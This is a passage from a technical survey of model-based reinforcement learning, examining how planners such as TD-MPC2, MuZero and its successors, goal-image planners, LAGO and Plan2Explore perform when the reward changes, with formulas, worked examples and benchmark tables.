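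The same experiments suggest that TD-MPC2's shared training is fragile when the reward changes. When the reward and value losses also trained the encoder, as they do in TD-MPC2, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs, and the number of successes fell by more than half.

### Getting rid of the old value

A developer can delete the terminal value. The planner then scores plan A at 3.0 and plan B at 0.5, and picks A. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) plans on a finite sum of rewards like this, so that one model can serve a changing reward function without adaptation. But the planner then ignores everything after the horizon. If the state at the end of plan B led to another 4 units of the new reward, B would be worth 4.5 and the planner would still choose A. This omission can cause failure even on an ordinary control problem. In *Goal-Conditioned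 Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024), a robot following a commanded path fell at the start of every run without a learned terminal value, although its planner looked 40 steps ahead on flat ground and 46 on slopes.

A longer planning horizon gradually gives the new reward more influence. At a discount of 0.99, the terminal value's weight falls from 97% at three steps to 37% at 100 steps and 5% at 300. But the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to the horizon, and prediction errors that a planner can exploit have more steps to accumulate. Spieler and Behnke found that longer horizons lowered scores in some environments. They suspect the cause is model inaccuracy, especially when the planning horizon is longer than the one used to train the model.

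The third option is to relearn the value function Q from experience relabelled with the new reward, as with Dreamer's critic. The policy prior must also be retrained, because Q's training target depends on its actions. Until both finish training, the planner's scores mix the old and new objectives.

Developers can do part of that work in advance by giving the value function a description of the task as an input. In the 2024 experiment, the robot's terminal value function took the target velocity and turning rate as inputs, so the robot could follow a new command immediately. Its computation took less than 9 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond control cycle. TD-MPC2's multitask version similarly feeds a learned task code to all five parts of the model. Both approaches handle objectives like those covered in training, but the original problem remains for rewards outside that range.

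Keeping the old score is useful when a new objective only modifies the old one, such as walking as before but with a lower body. *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) does this by adding the new reward to the old score, with an adjustable weight on each. If the new task is very different from anything in the training data, the agent may propose poor actions and need to search more.

### Goals instead of rewards

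Another group of planners has neither a reward head nor a terminal value. They encode a goal, usually a picture of the desired outcome, into a latent state and prefer plans whose predicted latent states come close to it. An early version in *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores a plan as

G = Σ exp(−‖zₜ − z_goal‖),

so each step counts for more the closer it is to the goal. To change the objective, the developer encodes a different goal, and nothing needs retraining.

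DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2025) applies this idea to images. It keeps a pretrained image encoder fixed and learns only to predict how actions change the encoder's output. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 video model that takes robot actions as input, also plans towards goal images. Reward doesn't influence the encoder or the dynamics in either system, so their world models depend less on the objective than TD-MPC2's does.

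The drawback of this separation is that a model trained only to predict isn't pushed to be accurate about the things that affect the task. TD-MPC2's model is, through its reward and value losses. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) addresses this mismatch by continuing to train the model during use. It proposes optimism, a bias towards models in which good outcomes look attainable, because the usual corrections need a reward or value function, which these planners lack.

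Without the terminal value, the planner is also limited to a short horizon again. A goal image gives a precise target when the goal is near, but little guidance when it lies beyond the reach of the search. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on navigation between two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Two recent methods that plan towards goal images never succeeded at the three longest distances.

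Their own system, LAGO, replaces the picture with a written instruction. One network does two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent state that the agent should reach when it is that fraction of the way to finishing. LAGO predicts five such subgoals, from ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 1, and a cross-entropy search over ten steps minimises

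J = Σₖ wᵏ · (−τ log Σₕ exp(−D(z̃ₕ, gₖ)/τ)).

Here D is the mean squared difference between the predicted state z̃ₕ at step h and subgoal gₖ, and w gives later subgoals less weight. When the temperature τ is small, each subgoal's term depends almost entirely on the plan's closest approach to it, so the path between subgoals can curve. LAGO predicts the subgoals again before every action.

In Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water ends the attempt, LAGO reached goals ten steps away in 84% of trials. A policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations did so in 30%. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.3, which pulls every step of the plan towards every subgoal, reduced LAGO's success from 80% to zero. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, LAGO succeeded in 29% and 11% of trials at the two longest distances, against 45% and 40% for the imitation policy.

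LAGO's subgoals provide direction beyond the horizon, as the terminal value does in TD-MPC2. They also depend on task data. LAGO learned its dynamics from 50,000 steps of mostly random behaviour, but its subgoals came from 10,000 expert demonstrations labelled with instructions. The user can choose a different instruction at the moment of acting, but the demonstrations limit which instructions will produce useful subgoals.

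### What a distance can express

Distance to a goal works for tasks that end in a recognisable arrangement, such as a cube in a particular place or a robot in a particular room. Subgoals extend it to tasks with a route. A single goal state cannot directly express several other common objectives:

- Running as fast as possible or collecting as many coins as possible, because no final state counts as success.
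- Using little energy or keeping away from people, because the cost of a plan depends on every step and not only on where it ends. LAGO's score contains no penalty for water, so the system has to avoid it through its predicted subgoals and dynamics.
- Anything that the latent state omits, like the lamp in the corridor example.
- Indifference. A picture of a cup on a table also fixes the arm's position and the lighting, and the planner may work to match details that nobody cares about. A reward function can ignore them.

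Latent distance can also be a poor measure of progress. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may have similar latent states but be a long walk apart. Some researchers therefore train the latent space so that distance approximates the effort of getting from one state to another.

A developer can add terms to the score, such as a penalty for large actions. This amounts to writing a reward function, and the score again omits consequences beyond the horizon. A vision-language model can instead judge how well each predicted scene matches an instruction. Barbeau and colleagues tested several such models, giving them the environment's true dynamics instead of a learned model. LAGO still beat the best of them by 44 percentage points in Kingdom and 7 on a robot manipulation task.

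### Computation per action

A trained actor chooses an action with one pass through a small network, while a planner has to run its model for every step of every candidate action sequence, in each round of its search. Spieler and Behnke counted the model evaluations and measured the time per action on the Acrobot Swingup task, using one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor. BMPC in the table is a 2025 variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating the planner.

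| Planner | Candidates × rounds × steps | Model evaluations per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 1,000 × 10 × 12 | 120,000 | 31.1 ms |
| TD-MPC2 | 512 × 6 × 3 | 9,216 | 20.8 ms |
| BMPC | 512 × 6 × 3 | 9,216 | 18.8 ms |
| Dream-MPC on BMPC | 5 × 1 × 3 | 15 | 18.2 ms |

At about 20 milliseconds per decision, a planner can make 50 decisions a second, but only on a powerful graphics processor that few robots carry. The time also depends on what scores the candidates. One of the vision-language reward models that Barbeau and colleagues examined took 451 milliseconds per observation. That model would need more than an hour per action to judge TD-MPC2's 9,216 predicted states one at a time.

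Spieler and Behnke designed Dream-MPC to reduce the search. It takes five action sequences from the learned policy, mixes in a little of the previous plan, and improves each sequence with one step of gradient ascent through the world model. This requires about 600 times fewer model evaluations, but the time per action fell by only 3%. A graphics processor evaluates hundreds of candidates in parallel, so evaluating fewer saves little time, and computing gradients adds work. The saving may be larger on a robot's onboard computer, which Spieler and Behnke did not test.

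Dream-MPC raised BMPC's average normalised score over 24 tasks by 20.5%. With TD-MPC2, whose policy is weaker, it averaged 433 points on eight DeepMind Control tasks, against 657 for the ordinary search. Dream-MPC depends heavily on the policy. When Spieler and Behnke replaced the policy's suggestions with random ones on a humanoid running task, the score dropped from 531 to 7, even with 512 candidates and five rounds of improvement.

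Relying on a learned policy for candidate plans is a drawback when the reward is swapped, because the policy learned from the old reward. TD-MPC2 draws most of its candidates from a Gaussian, so it has a better chance of finding a plan that the old policy would never suggest. With a fixed reward, relying on the policy can reduce performance very little. On the eight DeepMind Control tasks, BMPC averaged 711 points with search and 706 with the policy alone. Search mattered more on the harder HumanoidBench tasks, where BMPC averaged 769 with it and 428 without it. If the reward never changes, a developer who wants to reduce the computation per action therefore has good reason to rely more on a trained policy, at least on the easier tasks, but a new reward would make that policy obsolete.

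## How well does MuZero's model carry over to a new reward?

Like TD-MPC2, MuZero searches its model before every action. But MuZero's model isn't trained to predict the next latent state, which is the part of TD-MPC2's loss that doesn't depend on reward. It learns only to predict rewards, values and the actions the search chose. Such a model can be exactly right for one task and wrong about everything else, so there is little reason to expect it to work with a new reward. Later agents add a self-supervised loss, whose targets come from observations rather than the reward. Adding this loss helped MuZero on new levels of familiar games, but not on rewards it had never seen.

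### Three functions and a tree search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe an agent that learned these games without access to their rules. Its model consists of three functions:

- Representation: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- Dynamics: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)
- Prediction: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The representation function encodes the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next latent state, so it combines the world model and the reward head. The prediction function returns a value and a policy prior, which gives each action a probability.

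MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from the current latent state. It repeats three steps:

1. Follow the highest-scoring actions down the tree until the search reaches an action it hasn't tried.
2. Apply the dynamics function to that action, then the prediction function to the resulting latent state.
3. Pass the predicted reward and value back up the path, updating each action's average return Q and visit count N.

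The score in step 1 is

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in that state. The first term favours actions that have led to high returns. The second favours actions that the prior rates highly and the search has rarely visited. After 800 repetitions in board games, or 50 in Atari games, MuZero samples an action according to the visit counts.

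If a developer replaced the reward output of g, the policy prior and the values at the ends of the search branches would still reflect the old task, as in TD-MPC2. In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward comes with the last move, so a search that stops before the end of the game scores every line of play by the value function alone.

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the situation at its start and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics function for five steps. The loss compares the predictions with the record:

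L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here uₖ is the reward the agent received, zₖ is an estimate of its return from that point, and πₖ is the distribution of visits in its search at that point. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. No term contains an observation, so the latent state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or retain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

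MuZero matched AlphaZero, a predecessor that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on Atari. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents MuZero as evidence that a model can be useful without predicting pixels.

### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theoretical justification for such models: an agent with limited capacity should spend it on whatever planning needs. The definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and returns

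(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

This is the expected return from following π for one step and then receiving v(s′). A model with its own rewards and transitions has its own operator T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Larger sets of policies Π and functions 𝒱 are harder for a model to satisfy. If Π contains all policies and 𝒱 all functions, only the environment itself qualifies. It would work for any reward, because its transitions are correct. With smaller sets, a model's transitions can be wrong in any way that doesn't change the results for the chosen policies and functions.

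Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drop the choice of functions. A model is proper value equivalent for Π if

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where v_π is the value function of π in the environment and ṽ_π its value function in the model. They prove that if this holds for all deterministic policies, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. But v_π depends on the reward, so the guarantee applies only to the reward that defined it.

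Models that meet this condition can still have inaccurate dynamics. Grimm and colleagues trained one on Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent can't move diagonally. The model contained many diagonal moves, yet every policy had the same value in it as in the real grid. The errors cancelled out for that reward, but they might not if the reward were in a different place, and a planner could then choose a route that is impossible in the real grid.

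MuZero satisfies a weaker condition still. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that

C · E[L_MuZero] ≥ (proper value equivalence error for π)²

for some constant C, where π is the policy that collected the data. Making the loss small therefore makes the error small for that one policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning needs all deterministic policies. If the set omits even one and it happens to be the only optimal policy, the model can recommend something worse. A new reward will usually make a different policy optimal, and MuZero's loss may never have constrained the model's predictions for it.

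Grimm and colleagues raised MuZero's median Atari score in 500-million-frame runs by adding a loss for stored past policies and their value functions. This loss should help less with a new reward, because the stored policies were all trained on the old one.

### The door and the lamp

The corridor example showed that a latent state can omit a lamp that a later reward depends on. A second example quantifies the loss. A room has four states, since its door can be open or shut and its lamp on or off. The agent can push the door, which toggles it between open and shut, or press the lamp's switch. It earns 1 on every step that ends with the door open, and the discount is 0.9. If it always acts optimally, it earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. If it earns nothing on the first step and acts optimally afterwards, the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

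A model with two states, "open" and "shut", is sufficient for this reward. Pushing the door moves between them, and pressing the switch leaves the state unchanged. This model predicts every reward correctly, and its best policy is also the best policy in the room. It can't be used to evaluate a policy that depends on the lamp, such as pushing the door only when the lamp is on, but the best policy for this reward doesn't depend on the lamp.

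Suppose the reward changes to 1 for every step that ends with the lamp on. The developer keeps the two-state model and fits a new reward head to recorded steps. For every combination of door position and action, half the steps end with the lamp on, so the head always predicts 0.5. Each cell of the table gives the value of pushing the door, then the value of pressing the switch.

| State | Door reward, real room | Door reward, two-state model | Lamp reward, real room | Lamp reward, two-state model |
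|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, lamp on | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 10 / 9 | 5 / 5 |
| Open, lamp off | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Shut, lamp on | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 5 / 5 |
| Shut, lamp off | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 10 | 5 / 5 |

For the lamp reward, the model gives no basis for choosing between the two actions in any state, so more search would not help. If the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, every policy that ignores it earns 5 on average, half the available reward.

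The two-state model also minimizes MuZero's reward, value and policy losses, since the lamp doesn't affect any of the three targets. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state never affects the value of the policies in Π, a model can give that part arbitrary dynamics and remain proper value equivalent. The theory doesn't require a model to omit the lamp, and a large network may retain it.

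### What trained MuZero agents learn

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate MuZero's learned models are. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole in Cart Pole, 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the environment gave.

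The first evaluation tested each model on its agent's behaviour policy, the actions that MuZero chose after searching. The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with every additional step, up to the longest horizon used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

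The model's error also grew as the evaluated behaviour became less like the agent's own. He and colleagues enumerated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely the behaviour policy was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policies from other stages. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

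These errors limit what search can find. To isolate the model's contribution, He et al. removed the value network from the search and estimated values with random rollouts inside the model. They then replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, so the search had no learned preference between actions. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the learned prior, planning outperformed the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

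He et al. conclude that the prior saves computation and also keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's prediction errors were smaller on trajectories the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

This is a problem when the reward changes. Keeping the old prior concentrates the search on behaviour that served the old reward, while removing it leads the search into regions where the model is unreliable. He and colleagues kept the reward fixed, so they didn't directly measure the effect of changing it. They also caution that their results may not extend to agents with additional losses, and their three environments were simple and deterministic.

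### How much search helps after training

The search MuZero runs when choosing an action may contribute little to its performance. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, 9×9 Go, the puzzle game Sokoban and three simulated control problems. They varied when the agent could use its full tree search. In the table, a random policy scores 0% and the complete agent 100%.

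| Use of full tree search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy network had learned most of what search could add. Only Go and Acrobot, a control problem, benefited strongly from search after training. In a separate comparison without Go, search added 7.4 percentage points.

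Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search would help on unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes did very slightly better on new ones with up to 125 simulations, but much worse with more. Using the game's own simulator instead of the learned model helped more, but scores still levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. In another experiment, the agents used breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally. Performance collapsed even with the exact simulator, because the value function was inaccurate for actions the policy rarely took.

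So an accurate world model is not enough. MuZero also needs a value function and policy prior that fit the new situation, and a change of reward makes both obsolete. The mazes kept the old reward, so they were an easier test than a new objective would be. Hamrick and colleagues repeated some experiments with a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the results followed the same pattern.

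### Self-supervised MuZero on new levels and new rewards

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested new situations and new rewards separately. For new situations they used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. Each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames and then played levels it had never seen. They added one of three self-supervised losses to MuZero:

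- Reconstruction: predict future images.
- Contrastive: tell the observation that actually followed apart from unrelated ones.
- Self-predictive: predict the latent states that the encoder will produce for later observations.

| Agent | Mean normalised score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with MuZero's network | 0.36 |
| Q-learning plus a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
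| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

The benefit of self-supervision depended on varied data. With only ten training levels, self-supervision barely improved on plain MuZero, but with 100 or more the improvement was large.

Anand and colleagues also checked what plain MuZero's latent state contained by training a decoder on it, without letting that training change the state. In the game Chaser, the latent state contained the character's precise position at the current step, but the state predicted five steps ahead did not. With the reconstruction loss, the model tracked the position throughout. Unlike the lamp in the door task, the character's position matters for the score. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex environments even the dynamics relevant to the task may be hard to learn from reward alone.

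The experiments on new rewards used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent trains on ten tasks in the ML-10 benchmark or 45 in ML-45, and is then tested on tasks with unseen reward functions. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column in each group is the rate after 10 million more training steps on the test tasks.

| Agent | ML-10 training tasks | ML-10 unseen | ML-10 after finetuning | ML-45 training tasks | ML-45 unseen | ML-45 after finetuning |
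|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |

MuZero transferred better than Q-learning, but its success rate on ML-10 fell from 97.6% on the training tasks to 26.5% on new ones. Adding reconstruction made almost no difference on the new tasks before finetuning. After finetuning, the agent with reconstruction finished 3 to 5 points ahead of plain MuZero, but Anand and colleagues found no benefit in regret, which also counts failures during finetuning.

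The weak transfer has four proposed explanations. The model's data came from an agent pursuing the training tasks, and gradients from those tasks may have made the model over-represent the features relevant to them. The agent also had to discover the new reward function during finetuning, and it had only 15 frames of history from which to infer the task.

The experiment is an imperfect test of reward swapping because MuZero had to discover the new reward instead of being given a correct reward predictor for the task. Even an agent with an excellent world model could fail if it didn't know what to aim for, so the low success rates can't be attributed to the world model alone.

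### UniZero and ScaleZero

Later descendants of MuZero made self-supervision a standard part of training. *UniZero* (2024) replaces MuZero's step-by-step dynamics network with a transformer that reads the recent history of latent states and actions. MuZero encodes only the start of each training sequence, whereas UniZero encodes every observation in it. Its loss is

L = Σₜ [ β_z‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(h̄(oₜ₊₁))‖² + β_r CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + β_p CE(pₜ, πₜ) + β_v CE(vₜ, v̂ₜ) ],

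where h̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder and the β's are fixed weights. The first term, which trains the model to predict the next latent state, is the one that MuZero lacks and TD-MPC2 has. UniZero has no decoder. Adding one brought no improvement, which its developers take as support for the view that latent states need only contain what matters for decisions. They tested this on tasks the agent had trained on, so it doesn't show that the latent state is sufficient for other rewards.

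One UniZero network can learn several games at once. The games share an encoder and transformer, but each has its own dynamics head, which predicts rewards and next latent states, and its own decision head for the policy and value. On eight Atari games, a single UniZero averaged 0.46 on a scale where human performance is 1, against 0.32 for eight separate UniZero agents and 0.22 for a multitask MuZero with a self-supervised loss.

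The advantage disappeared with more games. Pu, Niu and colleagues (*One Model for All Tasks*, 2025) report that multitask UniZero averaged 0.31 on 26 Atari games, against 0.38 for 26 separate agents. When they trained it on eight games, its scores on complex games such as *Seaquest* rose and then collapsed, while a growing share of the transformer's neurons became inactive. They attribute this partly to gradients from easy games overwhelming those from hard ones.

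The ScaleZero agent replaces parts of the transformer with a mixture of experts, which sends each input through a few of many parallel subnetworks. It averaged 0.39 on the 26 games, though its median was 0.16, lower than the separate agents' 0.21. On 18 control tasks, one ScaleZero agent averaged 770 points, against 787 for separate UniZero agents.

Both systems share parameters between tasks, but they don't separate dynamics from reward. The control benchmark includes standing, walking and running with the same simulated body, so an agent that separated the two could use one world model with three reward heads. ScaleZero gives each of these tasks its own encoder. Pu and colleagues also tried freezing the shared network after an initial phase and adding small trainable modules for the unsolved tasks. This reached the target performance with 71.5% of the environment interactions otherwise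 needed. The same method might also learn a new reward with fewer interactions, but in that experiment the shared network had trained on every task before it was frozen.

### How much separation self-supervision restores

Self-supervised losses differ in what they force the model to keep. In the room with the door and the lamp, the two-state model perfectly satisfies UniZero's latent-prediction loss. From "open", it predicts that pressing the switch leads to "open", and the encoder also labels the next observation "open". The loss makes the dynamics agree with the encoder, but it doesn't stop the encoder from discarding the lamp. The loss would correct the impossible diagonal moves in Four Rooms, provided the encoder gave each cell its own latent state.

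A reconstruction loss would preserve information about the lamp unless the lamp filled too few pixels to matter to the loss, like the ball in *Video Pinball*. A contrastive loss would preserve it if the agent had to distinguish observations that differed only in the lamp.

Even an agent that reconstructs its observations keeps the value function and policy prior it learned for the old reward. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced to get more learning from each frame, might be used to replace them. It reruns the search on stored experience with the latest network to produce new value and policy targets. After relabelling that experience with the new reward and refitting the reward predictor, as with Dreamer, a developer could use the same procedure to retrain the value function and policy prior, though the search would at first get little guidance from the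 old prior.

An agent that pursues one reward leaves gaps in its data that self-supervision can't fill, so Anand and colleagues suggest a period of exploration before training on any task.

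## How can an agent prepare for rewards it has not been given, and what does that cost?

In reward-free exploration, an agent explores before it has any task, choosing actions that improve its world model instead of its score. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known agent of this kind, Plan2Explore, which builds on the first version of Dreamer. Exploring this way keeps any old task reward from shaping the latent state and the data. But the agent spends much of its experience on situations that no later task involves, and it usually scores somewhat lower than an agent that knew its task from the start. For small environments, theorists have worked out how fast the experience needed grows with the number of rewards the agent must be ready for.

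### Exploring first, learning tasks later

Plan2Explore works in two phases, each with its own algorithm. In the first phase the agent has no task reward. It records a few episodes of random behaviour and then repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model on all recordings so far.
2. Train an ensemble of five small networks on the same recordings, each of which predicts one step ahead.
3. Train an exploration actor and critic in imagination, with the disagreement among the five networks as their reward.
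4. Let the exploration actor act in the environment, and add what happens to the recordings.

The second phase begins when someone supplies a reward function. The agent uses it to label its recordings, fits a reward head to the labels, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination, as when a trained Dreamer is given a new reward. It then runs the new actor in the environment.

An agent that stops here has adapted zero-shot, because it learned the task without further interaction. For few-shot adaptation, it collects new episodes, adds them to its recordings, and repeats the second phase.

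Unlike a task-trained Dreamer, Plan2Explore learns its latent state without any signal from an earlier task. An exploration actor chooses its recordings, rather than an actor pursuing an earlier task. The exploration actor's objective is still a reward function, though, and it favors unfamiliar outcomes. The developer discards this actor after the first phase, but the recordings still reflect that bias.

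Labelling the recordings is easy in a simulator. In one task, the reward depends on how fast a simulated cheetah runs, which the simulator computes exactly even though the agent sees only images. With a physical robot, somebody would have to measure the speed or label the recordings by hand.

### Disagreement as a reward

Each of the five networks takes a latent state and an action and predicts the embedding of the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. The networks start from different random weights and see the recordings in a different order. Where the agent has plenty of data, they converge on similar predictions. Where it has little, each fills the gap in its own way. The exploration reward is the variance of their predictions,

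D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where K = 5, μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose that for one of the 1,024 numbers the five networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3, and the squared differences from it add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, which divided by 4 gives a disagreement of 2.5. The agent goes where the networks disagree, records what happens and trains them on it. If they now predict 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, the disagreement has dropped to 0.005, and the exploration actor will explore elsewhere.

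Random events do not trap the agent, because the networks' predictions can match even when the outcome is unpredictable. If a machine shows 0 or 10 with equal probability each time a button is pressed, networks that minimise squared error learn to predict the average, 5. Once all five do so, their disagreement is 0, although each prediction is always wrong by 5. An agent rewarded for prediction error, as in the earlier Curiosity method, would receive a squared error of 25 for every press and could go on pressing forever.

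Sekar and colleagues derive the same reward from information theory. The information that an observation h′ gives about the unknown parameters w of the environment is

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − H(h′ | w, s, a),

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about what comes next. The second is the part that would remain even if the agent knew the parameters, which is the machine's randomness in the example. Plan2Explore's networks assume the same amount of noise everywhere, so the second term is a constant, and the agent can maximise the information by going where the predicted averages lie furthest apart. With this simplification, disagreement registers only what the agent could learn about the average outcome. If two machines have the same average but one varies much more than the other, the networks may stop disagreeing before the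 agent has learned which is which.

Plan2Explore also differs from Curiosity in when it computes novelty. Curiosity computes it after the agent has visited a state and seen what follows, when the state is already less new. Plan2Explore's actor trains on imagined trajectories, so it can head for a place several steps away where the networks are likely to disagree. To test how much looking several steps ahead matters, Sekar and colleagues built a version that looks only one step beyond its recorded experience. On eight tasks, with a small amount of task experience at the end, this version averaged 259 points, compared with 644 for Plan2Explore.

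### What the 2020 experiments found

The main experiment covered 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies stand, walk, swing or reach. The agents saw only 64 × 64 colour images, and each experiment ran with three random seeds. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million environment steps (3,500 episodes) before it received a reward function. It then trained a new actor without further interaction with the environment. For comparison, a Dreamer agent received the task reward throughout 3.5 million steps. The table shows scores out of 1,000 for seven of the tasks and the average over all 20.

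| Task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Walker Walk | 911 | 766 | 966 |
| Walker Stand | 331 | 302 | 656 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 4 | 438 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |

Sekar and colleagues' agent reached 81% of Dreamer's score on average, although they write that it almost matches Dreamer. It came close on Walker Walk and beat Dreamer on Hopper Hop, but reached only 20% of Dreamer's score on Quadruped Walk. Seeking novelty also didn't always produce more useful data than random actions, since random exploration led to higher scores on all three tasks in which a simulated finger turns an object.

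Dreamer used 3.5 million steps to learn each task, so learning to stand, walk and run with the walker body would take it 10.5 million steps. A single exploration run of 3.5 million steps could serve all three tasks. Plan2Explore scored 331 on standing, 911 on walking and 429 on running, compared with Dreamer's 656, 966 and 784. Exploration without a reward can therefore save experience when several tasks share a body, but it performs worse on some of them. A developer with only one fixed task gets weaker performance and saves no experience.

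In the few-shot experiment, Plan2Explore explored for 1,000 episodes and then collected 100 to 150 episodes while pursuing the task. On eight tasks it averaged 644, against 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1,150 episodes. The zero-shot agents, with 3,500 exploration episodes, averaged 637 on the same tasks, so about 150 episodes with the reward helped roughly as much as 2,500 more episodes without it. This comparison is rough because there were only three seeds and scores on single tasks varied widely (531 and 849 on Reacher Easy, for example). But it makes sense that a little data from the region where the new reward is available would help much more than general coverage.

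Sekar and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data directly. They trained one Dreamer agent to make the cheetah run forward and another model with Plan2Explore, and then used each model to learn three new tasks without further interaction: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. For running backward, the reward per step was

r = max(0, min(v/10, 1)),

where v is the backward speed in metres per second. The Dreamer agent did well at running forward but failed at the other three, with scores comparable to those of an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four.

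Both agents had the same architecture and received a correct reward function for the new tasks. Dreamer most likely failed because its recordings showed almost nothing but a cheetah running forward. Its latent state had also been trained alongside the forward reward, which may have contributed. However, blocking the reward's gradients changed little in later experiments with DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, which suggests that the latent state wasn't the main problem. If so, replacing the reward head of an ordinary task-trained Dreamer will often fail for lack of relevant data, even when all its networks work as intended.

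### Benchmarks and newer agents

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the two phases into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. An agent first explores without a reward, then adapts to one of twelve control tasks across three kinds of body. Laskin and colleagues tested eight existing exploration methods on the benchmark, and none solved it.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) soon followed with a world-model agent based on DreamerV2. The benchmark lets the agent explore for up to 2 million frames without the task reward, then gives it 100,000 frames to learn the task. The developers also started task training after 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million frames of exploration to see how much each stage contributed. The benchmark is a sensible way to measure how quickly a prepared agent adapts, but it gives little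 weight to the resources used for exploration. These are small in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot, 2 million frames of exploration would take the largest share of the budget.

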